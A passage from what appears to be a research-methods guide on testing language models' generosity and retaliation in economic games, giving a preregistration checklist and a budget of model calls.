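The invented study belongs in the fifth row. Many real studies with 40 lineages will also fall there because their intervals are wide. For a result in the first row, a scatter plot of generosity against retaliation can reveal a curved relation.

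### Preregistration checklist and call budget

An analyst who tries several scores, margins and groupings could reach almost any row of the table. A preregistration, a dated public plan, prevents this if it fixes the following before the main study begins:

- **Units.** The models, how they were assigned to lineages, the rule for choosing one per lineage, and whether reasoning is on or off.
- **Prompts.** Every game, variant, wording and control version, and which wordings supply which score.
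- **Scoring.** How to calculate generosity and retaliation, with antisocial punishment and withdrawal of cooperation kept separate.
- **Exclusions.** What happens to refusals, failed comprehension questions and scores that don't vary. Contreras planned to exclude any model that refused more than 40% of questions or gave the same answer every time to more than 60% of them.
- **Reliability.** The method of estimating it and a minimum below which the study will draw no conclusion.
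- **Main result.** One correlation, at one level, with its correction for noise and its margin.
- **Control.** The measure of concern for earnings and its reliability.
- **Models of the data.** The multilevel equation and its priors, the factor models to compare, and the plan for leaving out each developer.
- **Decision rule.** Which numbers lead to which row of the table.

Analyses added later can still be useful, but the report should label them as exploratory and list every change to the plan.

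For the six core games, the budget is:

40 lineages × 6 games × 10 wordings × 20 trials = 48,000 calls

The 20 trials run each of a game's four variants five times. At the prices given earlier for short decisions, these calls would cost about $5 to $80 in total.

This total leaves out the random-draw and fair-treatment versions of the three punishing games, which add six conditions and double the total to 96,000 calls. Reducing the trials per wording from 20 to 8, two for each variant, brings it down to 38,400. With the variances from the earlier reliability example, this reduction lowers a score's reliability only from 0.907 to 0.905, so the experimenter should cut trials before wordings or control versions. These totals exclude calls for the measure of concern for earnings, the comprehension questions and the pilot.
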